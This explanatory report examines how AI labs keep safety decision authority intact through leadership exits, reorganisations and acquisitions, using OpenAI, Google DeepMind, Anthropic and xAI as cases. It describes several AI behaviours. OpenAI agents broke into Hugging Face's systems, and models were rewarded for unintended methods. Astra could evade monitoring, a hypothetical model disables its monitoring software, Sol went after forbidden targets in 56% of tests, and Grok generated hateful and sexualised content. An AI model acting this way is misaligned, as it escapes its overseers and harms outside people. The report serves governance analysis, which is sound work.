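# How AI labs govern safety decisions through leadership changes, reorganisations and acquisitions

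## Who makes safety decisions at an AI lab, and what a transition can change

A frontier developer, or lab, is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest capability available at the time. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI are the best-known. Before the company trains a model further, lets its staff use it or releases it to customers, somebody has to judge whether the model could contribute to severe harm, for instance by helping a user make a biological weapon or by breaking into computer systems on its own. California law and a code of practice under the European Union's AI Act call for large developers to document how they manage these risks, but the judgement is still mostly left to the company.

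A transition is a change in an AI lab's safety leadership, a reorganisation of its safety work, or a change in who owns or controls it. Labs keep going through transitions as safety leaders resign, executives merge or rebuild safety teams, and owners sell, combine or list the business. For example, xAI has become part of SpaceX, and OpenAI has restructured. Whether a safeguard survives a transition depends largely on who has the power to enforce it.

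### One model, from training to release

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 and published several accounts of the weeks before. The *Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI's safety framework, sets the rules for the release decision. A safety framework is a published document that sets out which severe risks a company tests for, what results call for safeguards, and who decides. OpenAI's covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research, with a "High" and a "Critical" threshold for each. A model at High needs adequate safeguards before release. A model at Critical also needs them during development, and the April 2025 text requires OpenAI to halt further development until it has specified those safeguards.

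A lab's safety teams are the first to test its models. They look for dangerous abilities, build protections and monitor use. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), dated 7 August, reports that the company had concluded the night before that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra. In one in-house test, the model had to attack a widely used browser while experts supervised for safety but gave no hints. Astra built a working attack in 29 hours, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). The experts then found that this copy of the browser lacked some of the usual protections, and Astra needed 12 more hours to adapt the attack to the official release.

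External evaluators, organisations outside the lab that test its models or review its safety claims, also had access. Irregular, a security company, found that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges involving flaws in real software and hardware, compared with 34 for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, so OpenAI's own finding was more alarming. SecureBio, a nonprofit, tested biological knowledge. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, concluded that Astra had abilities that could help it evade monitoring. However, the institute did not complete its tests of the model working as an agent, and it reported that limited time had restricted the depth of its analysis.

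Under the framework, staff compile the test results into a Capabilities Report. A Safeguards Report covers the planned protections, the evidence that they work and the remaining risk. Both go to the Safety Advisory Group, a body of OpenAI leaders from different parts of the company, which can recommend release, ask for more evidence or recommend stronger safeguards. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, makes "all final decisions". The same person appoints the group's members and chair, and can decide without the group taking part, so that it has no ability to "filibuster", as the framework puts it. The board can reverse a decision, and its Safety and Security Committee can delay a release until safety concerns are resolved, according to OpenAI's *Paris summit update on voluntary commitments* (2025).

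OpenAI did stop some work in Astra's case. Earlier in the summer, AI agents other than Astra had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during an OpenAI cyber evaluation. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), dated 18 August, described a two-week pause in reinforcement learning (training in which a model learns from rewards) on the latest models the company intended to deploy. OpenAI kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. Its *Path to Astra* (2026), dated 1 September, confirmed the Critical rating and reported that the large run had restarted on 28 August and that OpenAI judged the safeguards sufficient for release. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that OpenAI acknowledged the limits would block some of its customers' legitimate defensive work.

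OpenAI does not say in these posts who paused the training, who restarted it or who approved the release. It writes "we" throughout, and does not report what the Safety Advisory Group recommended or whether anyone objected. The framework narrows this down only to the chief executive or a designee.

A developer publishes a system card with a model to describe the tests, their results and the safeguards. The card can include unfavourable findings, as when OpenAI disclosed in Astra's system card that the model was harder to monitor than its predecessor. A risk report is broader. Under Anthropic's safety framework, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), it covers all of the company's publicly deployed models and some internal ones, appears every three to six months, and must explain whether the benefits justify the risks.

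Anthropic's decision process also differs from OpenAI's. In-house experts draft the risk report and colleagues criticise it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member responsible for carrying out the policy, then decide together whether the assessment is adequate and what follows for training and release. The procedure has no rule for resolving a disagreement between them. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake and elect part of the board, normally hear of the decision afterwards. They must approve the report themselves when the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that Anthropic's models add little to the danger already posed by other developers' models. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organisation GovAI, points out that the reports let Anthropic signal that it considers the industry's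 overall risk unacceptable even while it proceeds.

### What counts as control

Stop authority is the recognised power to halt a model's training, internal use or release. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the chief executive and board have this authority. The Safety Advisory Group can only advise them, although it probably knows more about any given model than the board does.

*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) bases its definition of control on this difference. Control in this sense means that specific, identifiable people or bodies are able to notice when something is seriously wrong, contest the decision, and block, halt or restrict what the lab is doing before it is too late to matter. Those who hold this capacity must also be accountable for failing to use it when they should. The paper distinguishes this institutional control from technical control,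 which concerns whether anyone can in fact monitor or shut down the system. A working off switch offers no protection if the people with access to it lack the information, authority, independence or time to use it.

The Hugging Face incident shows why the definition should include detection. OpenAI's engineers saw some unauthorised traffic from the agents in May 2026, but the company did not understand its wider significance until an audit in July. During those two months, OpenAI's leaders had the power to stop the agents but saw no reason to do so.

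The paper puts three questions to every lab:

- Who inside can say no, and who answers for saying yes?
- Who outside checks the decision, and what can they do if they disagree?
- What happens when AI builds AI faster than anyone can check the result?

Companies can easily answer such questions by describing a process, so the paper sets four criteria for a checkable answer. The table compares each criterion with what OpenAI published about its pauses in August and September 2026.

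| Mark | What the authors require | OpenAI's account |
|---|---|---|
| A named person | An individual with defined authority who can later explain the decision; a committee or job title is not enough | None; OpenAI refers to "safety, security, and research teams" |
| A date | When the arrangement took effect, or will | Wider monitoring of Astra from 7 August; large training run restarted on 28 August |
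| A number | Something that others can measure, such as how many decisions changed after a challenge | A two-week pause, and a 30-minute limit for clearing the most serious alerts before teams should pause the activity; no count of challenges |
| A stop | One that somebody has used or has tested under independent observation, or an honest statement that neither has happened | Used, by OpenAI's own report |

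Rosenbacke and colleagues hold that a response missing any one of the four is not an answer, and by that standard OpenAI's fails because it gives no name. The standard is demanding, and few companies seem close to meeting it. G42, an AI company based in Abu Dhabi, is a similar case. Its framework has a clear rule for pausing development when security falls short, and a governance board listed as four job titles. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a grading exercise, still gave it zero on whether it names an owner for each risk.

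Naming the person who made a decision could turn them into a scapegoat. To address this, the paper proposes including the name in a fuller record, made before the decision, of who supplied the evidence, who objected and what became of the objection. The public would see who overrode a warning, but objectors' names would stay confidential. The paper also warns against using the number of stops as a score, since frequent stops may mean either alert supervision or poor earlier work. It supports these proposals with governance theory and analogies to surgeons, pilots and bank supervisors, but concedes that the theory does not establish that the measures will work. Even without that proof, the four marks can be used to find out who holds a power.

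### What each kind of transition can remove

When a safety leader leaves, the lab first loses what that person knew, such as which tests were weak and which warnings the chief executive has already heard. It also loses any authority that rested on the leader's personal standing. Turnover can be quick. OpenAI formed its Safety and Security Committee in May 2024 with several staff members on it, and by April 2025 only the head of security and the chief scientist were still in those or similar roles, according to *Top OpenAI catastrophic risk official steps down abruptly*. Duties written into a policy can remain in place when the person responsible changes, though the successor still has to learn what the predecessor knew. *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy* records such a change in October 2024, when the post of Responsible Scaling Officer passed from Sam McCandlish to Jared Kaplan,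 both co-founders. An answer to the four-part test is therefore out of date as soon as the person it names leaves.

A reorganisation can change who receives test results and who sets the testers' pay, even if nobody leaves the lab. Executives can make these changes by closing a team, merging it with another or rebuilding it. Testers who start reporting to the executive whose product launch they assess lose their independence, even though they keep their jobs and skills. OpenAI's rules leave room for changes of this sort because the leadership chooses the members of the Safety Advisory Group, who serve one-year terms. Rebuilding a team can also give it authority beyond a right to be heard. For example, the monitoring that OpenAI expanded after the Hugging Face incident came with an instruction to pause suspect activity.

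Changes of ownership can affect the people who can overrule the chief executive. A change of control is a transaction after which a different person or company can appoint the board or direct the business. The new controller can remove independent directors and rewrite the safety framework. Legal duties, however, attach to particular companies. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to show how OpenAI meets its legal obligations, lists OpenAI OpCo LLC as responsible for compliance with California's law and OpenAI Ireland Limited for compliance with the European code. A buyer that moved the models to another subsidiary would have to work out which company owed those duties. Two kinds of deal change a lab's position without a change of control. A stock-market listing brings in outside shareholders but may leave the same people in charge. In a licence-and-hire deal,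 a large company licenses a lab's models and hires its leaders and staff without buying the lab, so the lab's promises remain with a company those people have left.

Written promises can also disappear through ordinary revision. Anthropic's earlier policy committed it to reduce the risk from its own models to acceptable levels whatever other developers did. The February 2026 version replaced that commitment with plans for Anthropic itself and recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic says it cannot promise to follow those recommendations on its own. Anthropic (2026) lists three more versions by the end of May.

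### An invented example: a resignation one week before release

Suppose a lab plans to release a model on the 15th. Its testers have found that the model sometimes switches off the software that monitors it, and they need ten days to check whether a fix works. On the 8th, the head of safety, who wanted to wait for the result, resigns.

In the first case, her power was personal. The chief executive had never released a model over her objection, but no written rule required him to listen. The testers and the advisory group are still there, and so are the unfinished test and the published framework. The chief executive can draw on all of them for information or advice, but he can still release the model on the 15th without breaking a rule, and the board can overrule him only if someone informs it.

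Suppose company policy forbids a release without the signature of whoever holds her post. Her departure then blocks the release by default, because nobody can sign. How long the block lasts depends on details that usually get little attention. If the chief executive alone appoints an acting head of safety, he can appoint someone willing to sign the same day. If the board has to confirm the appointment, or the policy sets a minimum period for review, the testers may well get their ten days. The chief executive could also try to change the policy. At Anthropic, the board would have to approve the change after consulting the Trust, and the company would have to publish it by the day it took effect. These requirements make a quiet change within a week difficult but not impossible.

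In a third version, a contract or statute lets a body outside the lab hold the release until the test is complete. The resignation doesn't affect that power, and the chief executive can't bypass it by appointing someone new. But if the head of safety was the person who sent the test results, the outside body may hear nothing before the 15th, so the contract or statute has to require the company itself to report them by a deadline before the release. Rosenbacke and colleagues, who propose an outside supervisor with this kind of power, judge that at most labs today an outsider can ask, warn or publish but cannot stop anything.

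If the lab had been acquired that week instead, the company policy would have offered much less protection, because a buyer can replace the directors who confirm appointments and approve changes to the policy. A statute would still have bound whoever ran the lab, but a contract would have helped only if its terms carried over to the new owner.

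## When safety leaders leave and safety teams are reorganised

In the invented lab, a resignation did the most damage when the head of safety's power was personal. OpenAI's head of safety systems is in roughly that position, because the Preparedness Framework doesn't require that person's signature before a release. Between May 2024 and October 2026, several people left that post or senior ones near it, and OpenAI reorganised the teams under them at least four times.

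### What a lab loses when a safety leader goes

Much of what a safety leader knows is never published. A system card gives test results, but it doesn't usually record the argument over whether a test was good enough or the fix that a product team promised for the next version, so a successor who reads it can't tell whether the team kept its promise. David Robinson, who resigned from OpenAI in October 2026, had led the safety reports for 12 launches, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). He wrote that his three and a half years there made him "among the longest-tenured employees at the company". If so, few of his colleagues can remember the reasoning behind the earlier launches.

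Safety teams can lose direct access to the chief executive even when nobody resigns. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, oversaw the safety and security teams directly until March 2026. He then gave safety to Mark Chen, the chief research officer, and security to Greg Brockman, the company's president, to free his own time for raising capital and building data centres, according to Intelligibberish's *Sam Altman Hands Off AI Safety to Build Data Centers*, which relays a report by The Information. In July another executive, Mia Glaese, took charge of the safety teams under Chen. Altman still has the final say, but the safety teams now have to take a warning through two research executives before it reaches him, unless the Safety Advisory Group takes it up. An interim successor may hesitate to call Altman directly, as a leader who has worked with him for years can.

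Willingness to object is harder to observe from outside. Outsiders may see a successful objection only as a release delayed by a few weeks, and may never learn of an unsuccessful one. Headcounts are a crude substitute. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who quit OpenAI in April 2024, told Fortune (2024) that about 30 staff had been working on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most tasks), and that only about 16 remained by August. He described "people sort of individually giving up". That is one former employee's count, and some who stayed may have been as ready to object as those who left. But people who keep losing arguments about safety have more reason to leave than people who never start one, so I expect objectors to leave first when departures continue.

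A safety team's place in the company determines which training runs its testers can look into and whose deadlines they work to. An integrated team belongs to the research organisation that builds the models. A separate team reports through another executive, or directly to the chief executive or the board. OpenAI moved towards integration in 2026, while Google moved one of its teams out of its AI lab.

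### From Superalignment to the merger of July 2026

OpenAI's Superalignment team worked on how to control AI systems far more capable than people. Its leader Jan Leike, the company's head of alignment, resigned in May 2024 and publicly complained that safety had come second to "shiny products" (Goldman and Kahn, 2024, *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*). OpenAI dissolved the team that month. Miles Brundage left in October. Meyer (2024), in *OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert*, describes him as the head of a team that worked on policy for the company and for society at large.

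The preparedness team, which OpenAI set up in December 2023 to assess catastrophic risks, outlasted both departures but kept changing leaders. OpenAI reassigned its head, Aleksander Mądry, and his successor, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, had also left the role by April 2025, according to *Top OpenAI catastrophic risk official steps down abruptly*. OpenAI disbanded a later team, Mission Alignment, in February 2026. Its leader, Joshua Achiam, became "chief futurist" and then resigned from the company in July, a few days before the next departure, according to Gizmodo.

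Johannes Heidecke was the next to leave. He had joined OpenAI in 2021 as a safety analyst and had run safety systems since 2024, when he succeeded Lilian Weng. His work included the tests for dangerous capabilities that the Preparedness Framework depends on. WIRED reported on 10 July 2026 that he was leaving after a reorganisation that put the safety teams under Glaese. She had been vice-president of research and head of alignment, and became vice-president of research and safety. Saachi Jain, who had previously led safety teams at OpenAI, became interim head of safety systems and reports to Glaese. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*, counts this as the second time in under two years that OpenAI had placed its safety organisation under a research lead.

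Chen explained the change in a memo to staff, writing that demands on safety were rising because "we are training models at a much faster cadence" and release cycles had shortened as a result. This could be read as a practical point, since a safety team that learns about a model late in a short cycle has no time to act. It could also be read as fitting safety work to a release schedule that nobody proposes to slow down. WIRED places Heidecke's exit after the reorganisation, but that order alone does not establish that he left because of it.

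Other leaders left that summer too. Sandhini Agarwal, who had led safety teams, left in July, and Chloé Bakalar, the head of ethics, left after less than a year in the job. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) reports their departures as part of a wider reshuffle before a planned stock-market listing, which also replaced the head of the revenue organisation. So safety leaders may have been leaving no faster than other executives. Robinson's remark about his long tenure also suggests this, because if three and a half years is long service at a company, most staff in every department are new. Showing that safety staff leave unusually often would require departure rates for the whole company, which a list of names doesn't provide.

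### The dispute over the preparedness team

In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the preparedness team at the end of July. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, relayed the report for The Next Web and added OpenAI's reply a day later. "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," a spokesperson wrote. The spokesperson said the company had research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement, all of whom reported to Jain. The Financial Times has not withdrawn its report. Constantin conceded that The Next Web should have sought comment before publishing.

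The two accounts are closer than the word "disbanded" suggests. In both, senior staff are in charge of particular risks, and according to the Financial Times those people work in existing teams. Nobody appears to have lost a job. The accounts differ on whether several specialists who share a manager count as a team.

It matters more who now looks at all of a model's risks together. Constantin's original article, written before the denial, argued that no single team did. According to OpenAI, the reporting lines all lead to Jain, so one person would have to notice when, for example, a finding about cyberattacks changes the assessment of AI self-improvement. She would have to do this while running the rest of safety systems, a job she had held for about a month. Her title in July was interim head, but in August the spokesperson called her "our head of safety". If OpenAI has made the appointment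 permanent, that helps a little, because a permanent head can object to a launch without wondering whether it will affect her chances of keeping the post.

Staff still produce the Capabilities Reports, and the Safety Advisory Group still receives them. But splitting specialists across teams can weaken the earlier work of deciding which tests to build and asking why two results are inconsistent. OpenAI could still do this work well as long as someone has time to coordinate the specialists.

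### What OpenAI missed in May and stopped in August

Detection had already gone wrong before any of these July changes. In June 2026, a month after staff first noticed unauthorised activity by the agents that later broke into Hugging Face, a monitoring tool raised an alert. The on-call staff who reviewed it decided the work could continue, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). OpenAI understood what had happened only after another alert on 19 July led to an investigation, Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*. OpenAI later acknowledged that, in hindsight, some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

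The warning signs are easier to recognise in hindsight, since large labs run enormous numbers of tests and odd actions by agents are not rare. But the people who saw the first signs and those who handled the June alert each knew only part of what had happened, and nobody with the authority to stop the work connected the information in time. OpenAI had also concentrated its monitoring on the runs it considered most dangerous and left some others unmonitored.

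The pauses came after the investigation. News reports in August linked OpenAI's "Critical" rating of GPT-6 Astra's cyber capability to its pause of a large training run. OpenAI's posts confirm both the rating and the pause, but the two are less closely connected than the reports make them sound. After its first warning about Astra on 7 August, OpenAI paused internal work on the model only where that work did not yet meet stricter security rules. The two-week pause in reinforcement learning, which affected some of Astra's training, followed the Hugging Face incident and was meant to secure the systems in which OpenAI trains and tests models.

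OpenAI explained in September that the large run that stayed on hold until 28 August was for future versions of Astra, so the hold did not delay the model that customers received on 3 September. It is unclear how much of the run had taken place before the hold, because OpenAI called it "planned" in August but wrote in September that it had "restarted" it. Some smaller experimental runs were still on hold on 1 September.

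Right after the incident, OpenAI halted the use of its frontier models in research clusters wherever a run could execute code or use tools with internet access. It then reviewed the work piece by piece before letting it resume. OpenAI reports that these stops caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". The new monitoring uses about a fifth as much computing power as the models it monitors.

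Neither OpenAI's posts nor press reports establish who ordered the pause. Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist, discussed it with reporters, according to Fortune (2026), but that doesn't mean he made the decision. A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had "voluntarily informed" the administration of its plan to delay Astra's release (*OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026). This is evidence against a government order, at least for the release. Based on the framework's rules, Altman or a designee most likely ordered the pause, but OpenAI has not confirmed this.

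Since August, staff below that level have had the authority, and the instruction, to pause an activity if they cannot clear a serious alert within 30 minutes. Safety, security and research teams all receive these alerts, but OpenAI does not say in its post whose view prevails if the researchers want to continue and the security staff do not.

The pause has several possible explanations, and the timing does not show which is right. OpenAI cites the July incident and the early results on Astra. Some people in the industry credited an open letter that asked the US government to help build a way of slowing frontier AI development if necessary. Fortune (2026) reported on 2 September that Pachocki and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had signed the letter and that OpenAI and Anthropic had endorsed it. The July safety reorganisation had also just taken effect. Any one of these four could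 plausibly have produced the pause without the other three.

### Robinson's argument about redundancy

Robinson resigned a month after Astra's release. In an essay in The Atlantic on 3 October, he called OpenAI's culture "broken", and he repeated the criticism a week later in an NPR interview, *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture* (Simon, 2026). He resigned shortly after reports that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers over an alleged leak, though TechCrunch reported no connection between the dismissals and his resignation.

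Robinson criticises what OpenAI calls iterative deployment, in which it releases a model, looks for problems, and improves the guardrails in response. He wrote that this method "by its very nature, guarantees periodic failures" (quoted in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'*, 2026). A lab can tolerate such failures while they are small, but Robinson thinks they grow as models become more capable, citing the Hugging Face breach. He also thinks that rushing from launch to launch leaves staff too little room to be careful.

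He finds that OpenAI lacks the redundancy of nuclear plants and airports. Redundancy means having several safeguards, so that harm follows only if all of them fail. It works best when they fail for different reasons. Suppose that two checks each miss one dangerous problem in ten. If their mistakes are unrelated, a problem gets past both about one time in a hundred. If the teams running them use the same monitoring data and work towards the same launch date, they will tend to miss the same problems, and the figure rises towards one in ten. A second team therefore adds much less protection if it depends on the first for its information than if it gathers its own.

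OpenAI replied that it continues to strengthen its safety and security practices. The network controls it described in August give that claim some technical support. They are meant to keep a single compromised program from reaching the internet on its own, which is redundancy in the engineering sense. Defenders of iterative deployment could add that nuclear engineers know most of the ways a reactor can fail, whereas some failures of an AI model appear only when many people use it. I find this argument convincing for ordinary products, where a lab can correct a mistake after release, but much weaker for a model whose makers believe it could attack well-protected systems without help. OpenAI's own framework already requires safeguards during development for such a model.

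Robinson criticises OpenAI's habits more than its rules. He worked on launches for years before the July merger, and his criticism of the pace applies to the whole approach. If he is right, moving the safety teams to another executive would not fix much by itself, since that executive would inherit the same launch calendar. He is one witness and has left the company, but he led the writing of the documents in which OpenAI told the public why each launch was safe, so few people are better placed to judge how much time there was for that work.

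### Google moves a team out of DeepMind

In August 2026 Google began moving the AI responsibility unit of Google DeepMind, its AI lab, into global affairs, the part of the company that handles lobbying and public policy. The unit's roughly 90 people test Google's models for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks and study how chatbots affect users psychologically. Erin Woo of the Wall Street Journal saw the internal email about the move, according to Shopifreaks' *Google moves DeepMind’s 90-person AI responsibility team* (2026). Staff told managers that the move would weaken their independence and let them see less of what the teams behind Gemini, Google's main family of models, were building. Some asked to join research groups instead. Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety* also raises a concern about the unit's ability to detect threats.

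Google had argued for the opposite arrangement two years earlier. In April 2024 it moved Responsible AI teams from its research division into DeepMind "to be closer to where the models are built and scaled" (Google, *Building for our AI future*). It moved other responsibility teams to a central Trust and Safety group at about the same time, and presented all these changes as making responsibility and accountability clearer. The argument for keeping teams close to model development is still a good one, and it counts against the 2026 move, because testers for biological risks need to know early what a new model can do and learn this most easily from the people training it.

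One advantage of the new arrangement is that a team in global affairs does not work for the executives who have to get Gemini released. But the team now works for executives whose job includes persuading lawmakers that Google's products are safe, and a finding that Gemini gives real help to someone making a pathogen would be awkward for them too. Both of the staff's fears could come true, because the unit may lose its visibility into the models and gain managers with a different reason to dislike bad news.

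The move was also part of a larger change at DeepMind. Demis Hassabis had stepped aside as its chief executive without a successor, and three engineers told Fortune (2026) that the rest of Google was gradually absorbing the lab and that power was shifting from London to Google's headquarters in California. The responsibility unit may have moved because of that consolidation rather than because of any judgement about safety testing. None of this shows that Google's tests have become worse.

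### Should safety teams sit inside research?

The first argument for integration is that safety teams need information about training. Problems with a model's behaviour often start there, and people who can't see the training can only try to block the results later. For example, when OpenAI investigated the Hugging Face incident, it found that training had sometimes rewarded models for getting results by unintended methods, which can reinforce the behaviour. A safety team that receives finished models might have noticed the behaviour, but finding the cause required studying the training run.

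Integration also makes it easier for safety work to get resources. Monitoring that adds a fifth to the computing bill takes capacity that researchers want for experiments. A research executive who is responsible for safety can allocate that capacity, whereas the head of a separate team has to negotiate for it with someone who has other priorities.

The objection concerns that executive's other duties. AI Datum Point's *The Safety Function Gets a New Boss* traces the reporting line from OpenAI's safety teams to Glaese and from her to Chen. Both also have to deliver research, which feeds into releases. When the head of a separate safety team disagrees with the head of research, the chief executive has to hear both and choose. A vice-president responsible for both safety and research can make the same choice alone. She may choose well, but nobody above her learns that there was a choice, so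 the board has no chance to reverse it.

OpenAI's record since the merger is the nearest thing to a test, and the order of events limits what it can prove.

| 2026 | Safety organisation at OpenAI | Models and agents |
|---|---|---|
| March | Safety passes from Altman to Chen | |
| Late May | | A team sees unauthorised agent activity |
| 27 June | | On-call staff let the work continue after an alert |
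| By 10 July | Safety teams move under Glaese; news of Heidecke's exit | Hugging Face incident under way |
| 19–20 July | | OpenAI traces the incident to its own agents |
| End of July | OpenAI divides preparedness work by subject, according to the Financial Times | |
| 7 August | | OpenAI cannot rule out Critical capability in Astra |
| 18 August | | OpenAI announces the training pause |
| 3 September | | OpenAI releases Astra |

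The merger did not cause the missed signals of May and June, because they came before it. They came after safety had begun reporting to the head of research in March, but a change in executive reporting lines is a remote explanation for how on-call staff judged one alert. The incident itself happened in the same days as the reorganisation, so the timing would fit both a critic's claim that the reorganisation was a distraction and a supporter's claim that the incident proved the old arrangement needed replacing.

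The August pause refutes one strong version of the objection, that a lab whose safety teams report to research will never stop its research. It is weak evidence for anything more, because almost any management would pause to investigate after its company's agents had broken into another company's systems. The decision of 7 August is stronger evidence, because OpenAI stopped some work on a model in response to its own tests, although the model had harmed nobody. But OpenAI made that decision less than three weeks after learning about the break-in, when caution was easy to justify inside the company.

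OpenAI gave Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, nearly impossible hacking tasks in a simulated environment that contained tempting targets they were not supposed to touch. Sol went after the targets in 56% of the tests, and Astra never did. OpenAI attributes the improvement to several long-running lines of alignment research, some of which changed the earliest stage of training. Close work between safety staff and model builders ought to produce this kind of improvement, and supporters of integration might cite it, but the research must have begun well before July.

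The speed of the release supports the critics' case. OpenAI went from "cannot rule out" to a public launch in 27 days, and the UK AI Security Institute reported that it had too little time for a deep analysis. A safety chief outside the research organisation might have asked for more time, but Altman might not have agreed, and Robinson's account suggests that launches were already rushed under the earlier arrangement.

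Later disclosures suggest that detection was the more persistent weakness. On 16 September OpenAI disclosed six more safety incidents and began introducing a new process for staff to report such problems internally (Fried and Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*). A month later it disclosed another four, including two it rated "critical" but did not discover or disclose until months after they happened (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*). A clear reporting process can help with detection wherever the safety team is placed in the organisation.

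On balance, the evidence favours keeping safety staff close enough to see the training, as OpenAI does and as Google did until August. It does not similarly support sending their objections through the executives who deliver the models. A lab can do the first without the second if testers work inside research but their head reports to the chief executive and can take a dispute to the board. OpenAI's 30-minute rule gives staff some of that independence when a monitor raises an alarm, but no such rule covers a tester who thinks a launch is coming too soon. That tester would normally have to persuade Jain, then Glaese, then Chen.

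## xAI's absorption into SpaceX

xAI, the lab behind the Grok chatbot, had only a handful of safety staff when SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket and satellite company, took it over in February 2026, whereas the safety teams that OpenAI and Google reorganised had dozens of members. Musk had started xAI in 2023 with eleven co-founders. Within eight weeks of the merger, all eleven had reportedly left, including the one who led safety. The lab has operated as SpaceXAI since July 2026 (Moon, 2026, *xAI is now officially known as SpaceXAI*).

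### Safety work before the deal

In February 2025, users noticed that Grok's system prompt (the standing instructions a chatbot receives before each conversation) included an instruction to ignore sources accusing Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder, said an employee had made the change without asking anyone (Fortune, 2025). xAI reversed it after users complained. To its credit, xAI makes these prompts public, which allowed users to spot the change, but one employee had still been able to alter a public product alone.

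In July 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok praised Hitler and posted antisemitic messages on X, Musk's social network, which had merged with xAI four months earlier. Curry (2026) reports in *Six xAI Co-Founders Exit Amid Grok Controversy, SpaceX Merger* that Musk sometimes intervened to make Grok "less woke", and that one such attempt briefly pushed it into extreme positions.

Also in July, xAI released Grok 4 without a system card, though it claimed to have tested the model internally (Nolan, 2025, *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports*). xAI published the *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) on 20 August. It reported strong chemistry capabilities and a large improvement in cyber skills, though outside testers still placed the model below a human professional at carrying out a whole cyberattack. It had not tested radiological or nuclear capabilities. xAI rated the overall risk as low,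 but customers had been using the model for about six weeks before anyone outside the company could examine that judgement.

For most of 2025, xAI's team responsible for preventing major harms, such as users building cyberweapons, had two or three people. The Washington Post's *Elon Musk's xAI mission tried to boost users* attributes this count to two people with knowledge of the matter and compares it with dozens of staff on similar teams at OpenAI and other rivals. Safety staff at X had also warned management repeatedly that its AI tools could let users make sexual images of children or celebrities. The tools stayed available even though X's managers had been warned, if the Post's sources are right, whereas at OpenAI in May 2026 the people who could have stopped the rogue agents didn't know what was happening.

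Three more safety leads left around the end of 2025. Intelligibberish's *When AI Safety Teams Quit* names them as Vincent Stark, the head of product safety; Norman Mu, who led safety in post-training and reasoning; and Alex Chen, who led work on the model's personality and behaviour. None of them gave a reason. Some later accounts date these exits to February, which makes them look like a result of the merger. The earlier date is more likely, because The Nation (2026) reported on 14 January that several trust and safety employees had recently left a depleted team. If all three belonged to the small team the Post describes, their exit would have nearly emptied it, but product safety and model behaviour may have been separate groups.

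From about 30 December, X users asked Grok to undress women, and sometimes children, in photographs. One analysis cited by Salvaggio (2026) put the output at about 6,700 images an hour. OECD's *xAI's Grok Chatbot Generates Harmful Content Amid Lax Safety Controls* (2026), a summary the OECD labels as AI-generated, gives a total of more than a million. That total is plausible, since Grok would have passed a million in just over six days at the hourly rate Salvaggio cites.

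xAI at first replied only that "legacy media lies". On 9 January it limited Grok's image tools on X to paying subscribers, while the separate Grok app went on making pictures for anyone, according to Bloomberg's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026). Critics quoted by Nolan (2026), in *Lawmakers and victims criticize the choice to limit Grok's AI image generation*, called the limit "insulting". X later announced that it had blocked the Grok account from editing pictures of real people into revealing clothing, for paying users too, in a statement that PBS read on air. Some countries had banned the chatbot altogether, as Landers, Cuevas and Craig reported. All of these restrictions came after public outrage, and none came from a test before release.

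### The terms of the merger

Musk announced the merger on 2 February 2026. Bloomberg's *Musk's xAI Merger Poses Bigger Threat to OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) gives the value of the combined company as $1.25 trillion. xAI accounted for $250 billion of this, according to The Next Web's *All 11 xAI co-founders have now reportedly left Elon Musk's AI company* (2026).

On 16 January, during the image scandal, Tesla had invested $2 billion in xAI at a valuation of about $230 billion (Electrek, 2026). xAI's price therefore rose by almost a tenth while governments were threatening action against its product. The rise is weak evidence of what independent investors thought of the scandal, since Musk leads Tesla, SpaceX and xAI.

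Musk presented the merger as a step towards data centres in orbit. In *X-odus*, Nolan (2026) notes that sceptics suggested a more ordinary motive, xAI's need for enormous amounts of money for chips and electricity. A stock-market listing was already expected, and SpaceX had gone public by early July.

The deal gave xAI a new parent company but left Musk in charge. He could already overrule anyone at xAI before February, so the merger did not bring in a new owner who might remove safeguards that an earlier one had protected. It is therefore a poor guide to what would happen if, say, a large software company bought Anthropic, but a better guide to what happens to a weak safety function when a much larger business absorbs its lab.

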